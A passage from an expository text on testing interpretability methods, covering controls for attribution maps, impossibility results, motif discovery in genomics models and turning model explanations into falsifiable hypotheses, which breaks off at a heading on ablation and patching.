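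In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images. A network can still reach over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorising the shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images. If an explanation is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't reflect any relation between images and labels, because shuffling removed that relation. With handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

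*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified these results by showing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. If an image contains only one object, a map can hardly highlight anything else, whatever the network has learned. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Researchers should therefore run the control on their own data instead of relying on a list of methods that passed or failed elsewhere.

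Attention maps can be just as misleading. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) planned to use attention maps to study how language models represent abstraction, for instance that a Labradoodle is a dog. When they shuffled the word representations, swapped positions or added noise to the attention calculation, the maps still seemed to show linguistic relations. They also found that by the middle layers, the activity at a word's position had become a mixture of several positions and no longer closely resembled the word's original representation. A strong weight between two positions in those layers therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a relation between the two words.

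The best-known warning about this kind of error comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise produce about 500 false positives.

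Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has a harder version of the same problem. They gave BERT, a language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main patterns in its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity, also predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably not be enough, because a random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and words like "awful" help predict whether a review is negative.

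They propose comparing the trained network with many random ones. If T is the quality of the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe, and B is the number of random networks, then

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all 20. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), only the middle layers did significantly better. Méloux and colleagues consider this control a very low bar.

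Some attributions do reflect what the model learned. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network. They trained a model to predict the effects of perturbing a gene. Then they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, to score how much each perturbation contributed to the predicted activity of every other gene. After five rounds of training, these scores recovered more of the known regulatory links than scores from untrained models did. The model's predictions were not yet better than those of untrained models, so the attributions revealed some learning that was not yet visible in the output.

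### Matched random features

Besides using untrained networks to see what a method produces without learning, researchers can test random features to see how easily the evaluation produces a positive result. Grundy drew random sets of genes with about the same expression as the top-ranked ones, and these sets averaged 14.9 significant associations, more than a quarter of the 54. This is probably because active genes are easier to detect and so appear on many published lists, while a standard significance test treats all genes as equally likely to appear.

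The gap between 54 and 14.9 shows that randomly chosen genes with similar expression don't do as well. It doesn't show that the gap comes from what the classifier learned, because the untrained networks and the ranking by mean expression also beat the random genes.

Abdelhalim and colleagues used a similar control on another common method, which tries to predict properties of a word, such as "has fur", from a language model's representation of it. If the prediction works, researchers often conclude that the model has learned the property. On a list of 541 concepts and 2,526 properties, the predictions had an F1 score of 0.25. When Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the properties so that they no longer had anything to do with the words, the score was still 0.10. Completely random values gave 0.01. The shuffled list was partly predictable because it was as sparse as the original, meaning that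 most words lacked most properties.

They describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the original ones, which overstates the result because the shuffled score of 0.10 is less than half the original 0.25. Their better argument uses the method's ceiling, which they measured by predicting each list of properties from itself. The ceiling was only 0.27 for the real list and 0.13 for the shuffled one, so the method came fairly close to its maximum in both cases. In another test, they replaced the correct categories of words with random ones, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This small drop is less surprising given that they left all other properties intact. The results support only the limited conclusion that researchers should compare such a score with the score on shuffled properties rather than with zero.

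The result of a comparison can depend on which features the control matches. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested whether their scores could identify the genes that a perturbed gene regulates directly, if an analyst checked only the six genes that changed most. The scores clearly beat both randomly chosen target genes and scores assigned to the wrong perturbations. They did not beat a stricter control, in which the researchers randomly rewired the regulatory network while keeping the number of links into and out of each gene. With only the first two controls, the scores would have seemed to identify direct targets. The stricter control showed that they identified genes that respond strongly, but did not distinguish which of those the perturbed gene regulates directly.

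The failure was specific to this sparse setting. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used all the known links, scores based on the perturbed gene's own activity beat 999 rewired networks at finding direct links (p = 0.001). The advantage was modest, and the scores did not identify whether a link raises or lowers activity.

### A ranking that needs no model

The third control ranks the features by a simple measure that involves no network. If this ranking works as well as the attributions, there is no reason to credit the network with the result. Grundy ranked genes by mean expression and also found significant, tissue-appropriate associations. A list of the most active genes in each tumour type is therefore enough to reach part of the conclusion.

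Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector for the same purpose, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the attribution maps, and it often marked the parts of an image that seemed relevant to the classification. The researchers warn that a viewer who expects an explanation will easily mistake the edges for one.

Attributions sometimes recover known marker genes far better than a ranking by expression does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found this when they trained classifiers for blood and brain cells on top of several existing models and checked whether the highest-scoring genes were known markers of the predicted cell type. For blood cell subtypes, the attributions also recovered markers better when the prediction was correct than when it was wrong, as one would expect if the classifier relies on the markers.

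Some of the models receive each cell as a list of genes ordered by expression, and relevance was concentrated at the beginning of the list. Those genes may be relevant because they are informative, or partly because they come first. Comparing attributions with expression can't separate these explanations, because a gene's position in the list is its expression rank.

### Other random seeds

Training starts from random weights, so training the same architecture twice on the same data gives two different networks. A peak that appears in only one of them may be a real feature of that network, but it is a poor basis for a claim about tumours.

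Grundy measured the overlap of marker genes between networks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The mean was 0.23 between networks with different random seeds and 0.20 between different configurations of the model. If two lists are the same length, an index of 0.23 means that about 37% of the genes on each list are also on the other.

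The explanations could still be faithful. Many genes are active mainly in the prostate, so two networks could recognise prostate tumours by different genes, and each attribution would correctly describe its own network. But because the lists overlap so little, a gene's place on one list isn't evidence that the gene is special. A researcher could instead keep only the genes that recur across many seeds, or group genes whose activity rises and falls together and treat the group as the finding.

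High overlap would not have been conclusive either. Jabeen and Ben-Hur's lists of interacting motifs hardly varied between training runs but were largely wrong. Untrained networks can also produce high overlap, because random networks all tend to favour the most active genes.

### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

Grundy tested directly whether the classifier uses the genes on the list, which none of the controls so far does, by replacing the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measuring the fall in the margin. The margin fell by 28.6 logits when the genes were ranked by gradient times input and by 29.3 when they were ranked by integrated gradients. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 28.6 divides the odds of the correct type against a rival by e^28.6, or about 2.6 trillion.

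The size of that fall means little without the other rankings for comparison. The genes ranked highest by the untrained network lowered the margin by 19.9 logits, about 70% as much, and the genes with the highest mean expression lowered it by 17.1. The classifier evidently depends heavily on very active genes, and many rankings will find some of them. The difference of 8.7 logits between the trained and untrained rankings is the best evidence in the study that the attributions reflect what the network learned, and the list of associations could not have provided that evidence.

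The random genes had 14.9 associations with published signatures, but replacing them changed the margin by less than one logit. A list of genes can therefore have plausible biological associations even when the classifier hardly uses any of them. Grundy concludes that such associations are not enough to show that an explanation reflects the classifier.

Deletion also has weaknesses. The altered sample may be unlike anything in the training data, which is Madsen and colleagues' objection to artificial baselines. If the network can use other genes in place of the deleted ones, the margin may barely change, as with the two redundant motifs. Replacing ten genes together reduces this problem but does not remove it. The test also doesn't show which parts of the network use the genes. Finding those parts requires changing the network itself.

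Passing all these controls would not show how the genes relate to cancer. Grundy found that the signatures mostly reflect tissue identity rather than processes specific to malignancy. This makes sense because a classifier only has to recognise the organ to tell a prostate tumour from a liver tumour, and healthy prostates make PSA too.

### A theorem about attribution scores

Controls can show that a score depends on what the network learned, but the score may still not answer the researcher's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for one common type of question, which is how a model behaves near a particular input, for instance whether slightly raising one feature would raise or lower the prediction. The theorem covers all methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method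 is complete if its scores add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

An example with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and take three models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x up to x = ½, and 2 − x after that
- h(x) = 2x up to x = ½, and 2 − 2x after that

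By completeness, the score equals the prediction at 1 minus the prediction at 0, which is 1 for f, 1 for g and 0 for h. Although f and g have the same score, slightly raising x from 1 raises f and lowers g. At that point h is the most sensitive of the three, yet its score is 0. The score measures the total change in the prediction from the baseline to x = 1, but the question is how the prediction changes near x = 1.

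The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, with a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. Then for any two local behaviours, and any rule that uses the score to decide between them,

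specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right about models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right about models with the second. No rule can guarantee that the two add up to more than 1, which is what flipping a coin gives (0.5 + 0.5). If the model is known to be linear, the second assumption fails and the scores are reliable.

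This worst case may not apply to the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient and two other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

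This is compatible with Grundy, where integrated gradients did best and the plain gradient failed, because the two studies tested different changes. Bilodeau and colleagues mostly varied a feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, which favours the gradient. Grundy replaced the values of ten genes at once. The gradient can be steep for a gene that is nearly silent in a tumour, but replacing a value already close to zero may change very little. No method is best for both purposes, so a researcher has to decide on the question before choosing a method.

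In genomics, the theorem also applies more directly to models that take gene activity as input than to models that take DNA sequence. Gene activity varies almost continuously, as the proof requires. Each position in a DNA sequence has only four possible letters, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend their argument only to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

Their remedy is to run the model on many altered inputs and check the outputs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features alters the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The method takes a lot of compute for a large model, but it answers the user's question.

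*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result for much simpler functions. It shows that scores for single features can fail even with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. Genes that rise and fall together form such groups, so this result fits with the low overlap between Grundy's lists.

### Several explanations for one network

Beyond scores, researchers who study the inside of a network look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and for the algorithm it carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual criteria single out one such explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

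Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three units that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers tried every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 placements between them. These matches had passed a causal test, in which changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output from both.

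The number of explanations grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to four tasks, but did not make the explanation unique. Preferring the simplest circuit did not isolate a single explanation either.

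These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest networks. They leave open whether having many valid explanations matters. Several may work equally well if they are only meant to help predict and control the network, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. It matters more to someone who wants to use the algorithm as a hypothesis about cells, because two algorithms that fit the same network can imply different biology.

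In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues propose to deal with this by treating explanations as statistical estimates. The researcher first specifies which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, answer of e to q)]

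where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If exactly one of the allowed explanations has the smallest L, the question has a unique answer that more data can help to find. If many are tied, more data of the same kind won't help, and the researcher needs either more discriminating questions or a narrower class of explanations. In both cases, Méloux and colleagues want papers to report the uncertainty, as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval.

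The proposal is still more a framework than a working procedure, but part of it is easy to adopt. A ranking of genes from one trained network is a single estimate. A researcher can retrain the network 20 times and report how many times each gene ranked in the top ten, next to the same count for 20 untrained networks.

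## Turning a peak into a hypothesis that can fail

A gene that ranks in the top ten in all 20 trained networks and in none of the 20 untrained ones probably deserves an experiment. But nobody can test the statement that it "matters for prostate cancer", because almost any result would be compatible with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on such statements, and show how to improve one about neurons that respond to a particular feature of an image. The claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function can't be tested, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them wouldn't show that the network needs them. A better prediction is that accuracy will fall when a researcher disables them. The strongest version predicts that disabling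 neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also state a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons. If so, removing the combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Getting from a peak to a prediction this specific takes several steps. The researcher collects peaks from many inputs and groups the ones that recur, then adds and removes the resulting pattern in the model's input to see how the model's output changes. The researcher can then name the pattern, list other explanations for it and write down what an experiment should find.

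### From many peaks to one pattern

A peak in a single DNA sequence may be noise, but similar peaks in thousands of sequences probably aren't. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) looked for such recurring peaks in BPNet, a network they built to predict where transcription factors bind. They measured the binding of four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) in mouse embryonic stem cells, using a method that locates a protein on DNA to nearly a single letter, and trained BPNet to predict these measurements from 1,000 letters of sequence. On chromosomes left out of the training, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. They then used DeepLIFT to score how much each letter in about 148,000 regions contributed to the predicted binding of each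 protein.

To group the peaks, they used a program called TF-MoDISco. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe how it works:

1. The program slides a short window along each sequence and adds up the scores inside it. It keeps windows whose totals are higher than expected by chance, judged from shuffled sequences or from a curve fitted to the low scores.
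2. It compares the remaining segments with one another, trying different alignments and both strands of the DNA, and groups similar ones.
3. It aligns the segments in each group and averages their scores position by position. The average is the motif.
4. It tries to split each motif in two, and keeps the halves apart if their correlation is below 0.8. It also merges motifs that are nearly the same.

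The measure of similarity in the second step affects which peaks end up together. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a segment with scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). A second segment, (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), has the same score at only one position, while a third, (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), has the same scores at six. Yet the first segment's correlation is 0.98 with the second and only 0.87 with the third, because a correlation multiplies scores and so gives the largest ones the most weight. TF-MoDISco instead uses

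similarity(a, b) = Σ ± min(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|) / Σ max(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|)

with a plus where the two scores have the same sign and a minus where they differ. This gives 4/11 for the second segment and 7/11 for the third.

TF-MoDISco found 51 patterns in BPNet's scores. Eighteen were more than 40 letters long, and most of these overlapped with known repeats, mainly remains of viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. The copies share nearly all their letters because they have a common ancestor, so a count of frequent letters would pick out the whole repeat, but the averaged scores picked out only the short parts that contributed to predicted binding. Many of the other 33 patterns were slight variants of each other, and Avsec and colleagues chose 11 of the 33 to study further. These motifs appeared again when five models were trained on different parts of the data.

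Biologists now use this procedure on a large scale. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of a database of binding motifs, includes motifs for 240 human transcription factors that its curators obtained with BPNet, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco and checked against experiments outside cells.

### Adding the pattern and taking it away

Once the pattern is known, a researcher can use the model for two quick experiments. The first is to put the pattern into random sequences, which tests whether it is sufficient to raise the prediction. The other is to scramble it in a natural sequence, which tests whether it is necessary there. Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, define a score for each:

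isolation score = log (average prediction with the motif / average prediction without it)

context score = log (prediction for the natural sequence / average prediction with the motif scrambled)

The isolation score averages over 256 random sequences, so motifs that occur in some of them by chance have little influence. The context score averages over 16 random replacements of the motif.

Comparing the two scores shows how a motif works with its neighbours. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂), in which either of two motifs is enough for full activity, is one of three simple examples. The table uses differences instead of logarithms because some predictions are zero.

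| Predicted activity | First motif added alone | First motif removed, second present |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂): either is enough | 1 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2: each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁x₂: both are needed | 0 | 1 |

A motif that has more effect in context than alone depends on its neighbours. If it has less effect in context, other parts of the sequence can compensate for its loss.

Weilert and colleagues studied low-affinity motifs, which match a transcription factor's preferred sequence poorly and bind it weakly. They used ChromBPNet, a model adapted from BPNet to predict how accessible each stretch of DNA is (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, *ChromBPNet*, 2025). For the joint motif of Oct4 and Sox2, they compared 5,000 strong, 5,000 medium and 5,000 weak examples. The strong ones had about 35% more effect in context than alone, while the weak ones had about three times as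 much effect in context as alone. A researcher who had tested motifs only in random DNA would have greatly underestimated the effect of the weak ones.

They suspected that the weak motifs were cooperating with others nearby. To test this in the model, they scrambled each motif of a pair separately and then both together. If AB is the prediction with both motifs, A and B are the predictions with only one, and N is the prediction with neither, the motifs cooperate when

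AB − N > (A − N) + (B − N)

All pairs of motifs that open DNA by themselves met this condition. The effect mostly occurred when the two motifs were within 200 letters of each other, and it was strongest below 70. That is about the scale of a nucleosome, the protein spool around which cells wind their DNA. DNA on a spool is hard to access, which suggested the hypothesis that two transcription factors help each other remove the same nucleosome.

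The model's predictions fit neither of two simpler hypotheses. If the two proteins had to be present together, a single motif would have no effect. If each removed the nucleosome independently, their joint effect would be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if one protein succeeds in 30% of cells and the other in 20%, at least one succeeds in 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 44%, not 50%. Weilert and colleagues conclude that they can rule out both hypotheses, although most of the evidence comes from the model, which they checked with CRISPR edits at a few places in the genome. They also warn that a sequence with several scrambled motifs may be too unlike the training data for reliable predictions.

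Weilert and colleagues then used a mathematical model of nucleosome removal to predict which regions would lose accessibility faster as cells gradually lost Oct4. Cooperation should raise the highest accessibility that a motif can bring about, so regions where an Oct4–Sox2 motif has partners nearby should lose accessibility faster than regions where it stands alone. Published data from cells that lost their Oct4 over 15 hours matched this prediction. As a control, the team used regions with a Sox2 motif but no Oct4–Sox2 motif, where Oct4 should make no difference. Having partners nearby didn't speed up the loss in those regions.

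### Names from people who don't know the answer

Researchers usually name a DNA motif by finding the most similar one in a database. The match often identifies a family of proteins rather than a single one, because related transcription factors bind similar sequences. For this reason, *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025) treats the names it assigns to ChromBPNet's peaks as still needing experimental validation.

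There is no such database for faces, and researchers who study a heat map for long enough may find whatever they had in mind. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) call this the "Rorschach test problem" in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, and they solve it by leaving the naming to other people. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the mug shot alone. The network was far from accurate, with an AUROC of 0.625, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information, and the mug shot accounted for between a quarter and almost half of the predictable variation. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points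 between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predicted chance of detention, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether the network had only picked up something researchers already knew about. Age, gender, race, skin colour and four impressions that psychologists had studied (dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence) together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Guesses by people paid for accuracy didn't account for the rest.

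To find out what else the network had picked up, they made pairs of artificial faces that differed as little as possible except in predicted detention. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, explain the technique. The obvious approach is to change each pixel in the direction that raises the prediction r most, but the result no longer looks like a face. So the researchers first train a second network g, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face, and then change the list instead:

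z ← z + η∇r(g(z))

Here η is the step size. As a check, applying the same procedure to a network that predicts age makes faces look older.

Ludwig and Mullainathan showed the pairs to online workers, who guessed which face the network rated as more likely to be jailed and then learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. When asked to describe the difference, many independently said that one face looked better groomed. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and these ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then made new pairs with grooming held constant, and people described one face as heavier or rounder.

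Both named features also predicted judges' detention decisions. Judges detained about 23% of defendants overall. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for defendants with the heaviest faces than for those with the least heavy. Both features still predicted release after controlling for demographics and the known facial impressions. People working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

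But the names cover only a small part of what the network learned. According to Dell and Rambachan, the two new features and all the known ones together explain 27% of the variation in its predictions, only about 5 points more than the known ones alone. Some of the rest may never get a name by this method, since people can only name what they already have a concept for.

Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether a well-groomed face makes judges more likely to release a defendant. They ran a laboratory experiment in which volunteers played the judge and saw criminal records with randomly altered faces. The volunteers chose jail more often for defendants with less groomed and less heavy faces. Because the alterations were random, the experiment shows that they affected the volunteers' decisions, but real judges may respond differently.

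### Names for features of text

Researchers can't yet morph text in this way. They could ask a language model to rewrite a document so that it scores higher, but they would have to say what to change, which is what they want to discover. Instead, they compare real documents. Dell and Rambachan describe a study by Baron and colleagues of case notes from child protection investigations in Michigan. The study grouped cases with similar risk according to administrative data, so that these data could not explain differences within a group. A language model then compared the notes that most and least strongly predicted that a case would be opened. It returned five themes, such as evidence of adequate care, that together captured about 84% of the predictive signal in the notes. The best investigators recorded evidence of adequate care 10.1 percentage points more often than others. A trial could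 therefore test the hypothesis that training other investigators to look for evidence against abuse would improve their decisions.

Dell and Rambachan explain how HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, generates hypotheses from sparse autoencoder features. A researcher first converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. A sparse autoencoder then re-expresses the embeddings as features that each ideally track one concept. This step needs no information about the outcome, so it can use large amounts of unlabelled text. The researcher keeps the features that best predict the outcome. For each one, a language model compares texts where the feature is active with texts where it is not, and describes the difference. That description becomes the hypothesis, which the researcher tests on texts that were not used to produce it.

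Dell and Rambachan tried this on 2,951 people's explanations of inflation, with 589 held out for testing. The outcome was how much inflation each person expected. R² is the share of variation in that outcome that a model predicts.

| Information used | R² on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Ten background variables | 0.108 |
| Background and 20 features | 0.167 |
| Background and the names of the 20 features | 0.147 |
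| Background and 479 hand-coded features | 0.184 |

Some of the names matched categories that economists had coded by hand, such as monetary policy and supply chains. Others were new, such as pipeline shutdowns and government "giveaways". The 20 automatically generated names recovered about half of what the 479 hand-coded features added.

### When a fluent name fits badly

In the same table, the features added 0.059 to R² and their names only 0.039, so about a third of the added predictive power was lost when the names replaced the features. The exact share is uncertain because there were so few test answers, but Movva and colleagues also found a loss. The wording of a name doesn't show how large the loss is, because a language model will write an equally fluent phrase for a feature that tracks one idea and for one that mixes several.

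A name can perfectly separate the active and inactive examples used to produce it and still describe the feature badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature is active in 200 of 2,000 answers. A language model is given the 20 answers where the feature is strongest and 20 where it is inactive, and generates the name "blames the president". The name fits all of the first 20 and none of the second. But only 60 of the other 180 active answers blame the president, and 90 of the 1,800 inactive answers also do. The name therefore fits only 80 of the 200 answers where the feature is active (40%), and the feature is active in only 80 of the 170 answers that blame the president (47%).

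A random sample of all the answers would have exposed the problem. Answers written to test the name can also show what is wrong with it. A researcher could write some that blame the president without using the word "president" ("the man in the White House did this") and others that use the word without blaming him ("I don't hold the president responsible"). If the feature is active for the second kind and inactive for the first, it tracks the word rather than the opinion. The researcher should then choose a new name and test it on new answers, since the old ones influenced the choice.

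Leavitt and Morcos give a similar example for images, from Huszár. A neuron may respond most to random static. A search for the single image that best represents what it responds to may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the average of static. A researcher might naturally conclude that the neuron detects grey, but showing it grey squares would refute this.

A hypothesis about "the Oct4–Sox2 motif" also has to specify which sites it covers, because having the right letters isn't enough to make a site functional. Biologists traditionally find a motif by scanning the genome for similar letters. Weilert and colleagues examined the 5,000 sites that best matched the Oct4–Sox2 motif among those their model-based method had not picked out, and found almost no specific binding there.

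### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even when a pattern is named accurately, we may still not know why it predicts the outcome. For example, ChromBPNet learns from accessibility data, which are commonly collected using Tn5, an enzyme that cuts accessible DNA and inserts short artificial pieces of DNA at the cuts. When Pampari and colleagues trained a network on such data without correction, the attributions for total accessibility recovered well-known transcription factor motifs. The attributions for the exact distribution of insertions also produced several patterns that matched no transcription factor but resembled the sequences Tn5 prefers.

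Comparing the network with an untrained one would not have revealed the problem, because the network had learned these patterns from its data. But the enzyme explanation can be tested. If Tn5 produces the patterns, a network trained only on closed DNA, where transcription factors don't bind, should learn them too. Such a network did learn them, and it gave no detectable score to a binding site of the transcription factor CTCF. Far fewer spurious patterns appeared with data from an assay that uses another enzyme, DNase-I, and one of them matched that enzyme's preference. ChromBPNet corrects for this by learning the enzyme's preferences separately.

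Sometimes the analysis leaves two explanations. When Avsec and colleagues put pairs of motifs into random DNA at varying distances, BPNet predicted that Nanog binds more strongly when its motif is near another Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif. The effect rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, which is one turn of the DNA helix, so the partners seem to help most when they are on the same side. Avsec and colleagues suggest that Nanog may interact with its neighbours directly, or that it may prefer the exposed side of DNA wound around a nucleosome. The model can't distinguish these explanations because both produce the same binding data. An experiment with purified proteins on bare DNA probably could, since the 10.5-letter pattern should persist if Nanog interacts with its neighbours directly and disappear if the pattern depends on nucleosomes.

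### Writing the prediction down first

BPNet also predicted that Sox2 helps Nanog bind but Nanog does not help Sox2. This is a good hypothesis to test because breaking each motif in turn gives a different combination of results for each possible relation between the proteins.

| Hypothesis | Nanog binding after breaking the Sox2 motif | Sox2 binding after breaking the Nanog motif |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 helps Nanog | Falls | Stays the same |
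| Nanog helps Sox2 | Stays the same | Falls |
| Each helps the other | Falls | Falls |
| Neither helps the other | Stays the same | Stays the same |

An experimenter who broke only the Sox2 motif couldn't distinguish the first hypothesis from the third, so the result that should stay the same matters as much as the one that should change. When Avsec and colleagues made both edits with CRISPR, the results matched the first row.

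The prediction should also include the size of the effect. A model like BPNet predicts a size for each site, but researchers still have to decide how large a deviation counts as a failure. Weilert and colleagues report that the effects of their edits "differed slightly" from the predicted ones, and readers can judge such a statement better if the researchers set the margin beforehand. A prediction of no change also needs a margin. If an experiment can only detect a fall of 30% or more, finding no significant change is compatible with a fall of 20%. With made-up numbers, a hypothesis that makes clear which results would contradict it might be: "In mouse embryonic stem cells, breaking this Sox2 motif will lower Nanog binding at the neighbouring Nanog motif by at least half of the predicted amount, and breaking the Nanog motif will change Sox2 binding by less than 10%."

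Predictions written after the result are much weaker evidence, because a researcher can nearly always find some version of the hypothesis that fits. Testing many hypotheses creates a related problem, especially now that language models can generate thousands of them. Dell and Rambachan cite a study by Zhong and colleagues in which only 13 of 3,296 candidate hypotheses remained after correction for the number of tests. They recommend generating hypotheses from one part of the data and testing them on another. Even then, the hypothesis that performs best on the test data will look better than it is, because luck is part of why it came first. Its effect in a new experiment will probably be smaller, and the written prediction should allow for this.

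### A case where proof replaces experiment

In mathematics, a single counterexample can refute a hypothesis, and a proof can establish it for every case. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used attribution to find a relation between two descriptions of knots, which mathematicians define as closed loops in space. One description is algebraic and includes a whole number called the signature, σ. The other is geometric. For most knots, the space around the knot has a definite shape, with measurable properties such as volume. Ludwig and Mullainathan count this among problems where the basic laws are known and the difficulty is working out their consequences.

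Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, and it did much better than chance. This suggested that a relation existed, but not what it was. Attribution by gradients pointed to three of the many inputs, which are the parts of two quantities, λ and μ, that describe the geometry close to the knot. A network trained on these three inputs alone did about as well. The mathematicians on the team then combined them into one number, the slope, which is the real part of λ/μ, and noticed that it was usually close to twice the signature. They conjectured that the gap is never much larger than the volume allows:

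|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. The conjecture held up in several large collections of knots. But the researchers also looked for knots that might break it, and managed to construct some from braids of a special form.

They then found a corrected version and proved it:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here r is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its narrowest point. The proof doesn't depend on the network or the attribution scores. The first conjecture had looked so good partly because the radius is rarely very small, even for knots of large volume, so the extra factor hardly matters in most collections of knots.

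## Testing a hypothesis about the model by changing the model

A proof settled the question about knots, but nobody can yet prove how a large network arrives at an answer. Researchers can, however, experiment on a network in a way that biologists can't on a cell: they can read every internal number, change one, leave the rest alone and run the network again on exactly the same input. This comes close to the "surgical" intervention in the philosophers' account of causation. Such changes are the main way to test a hypothesis about the model itself, but it is easy to conclude too much from them.

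### Ablation, patching and steering

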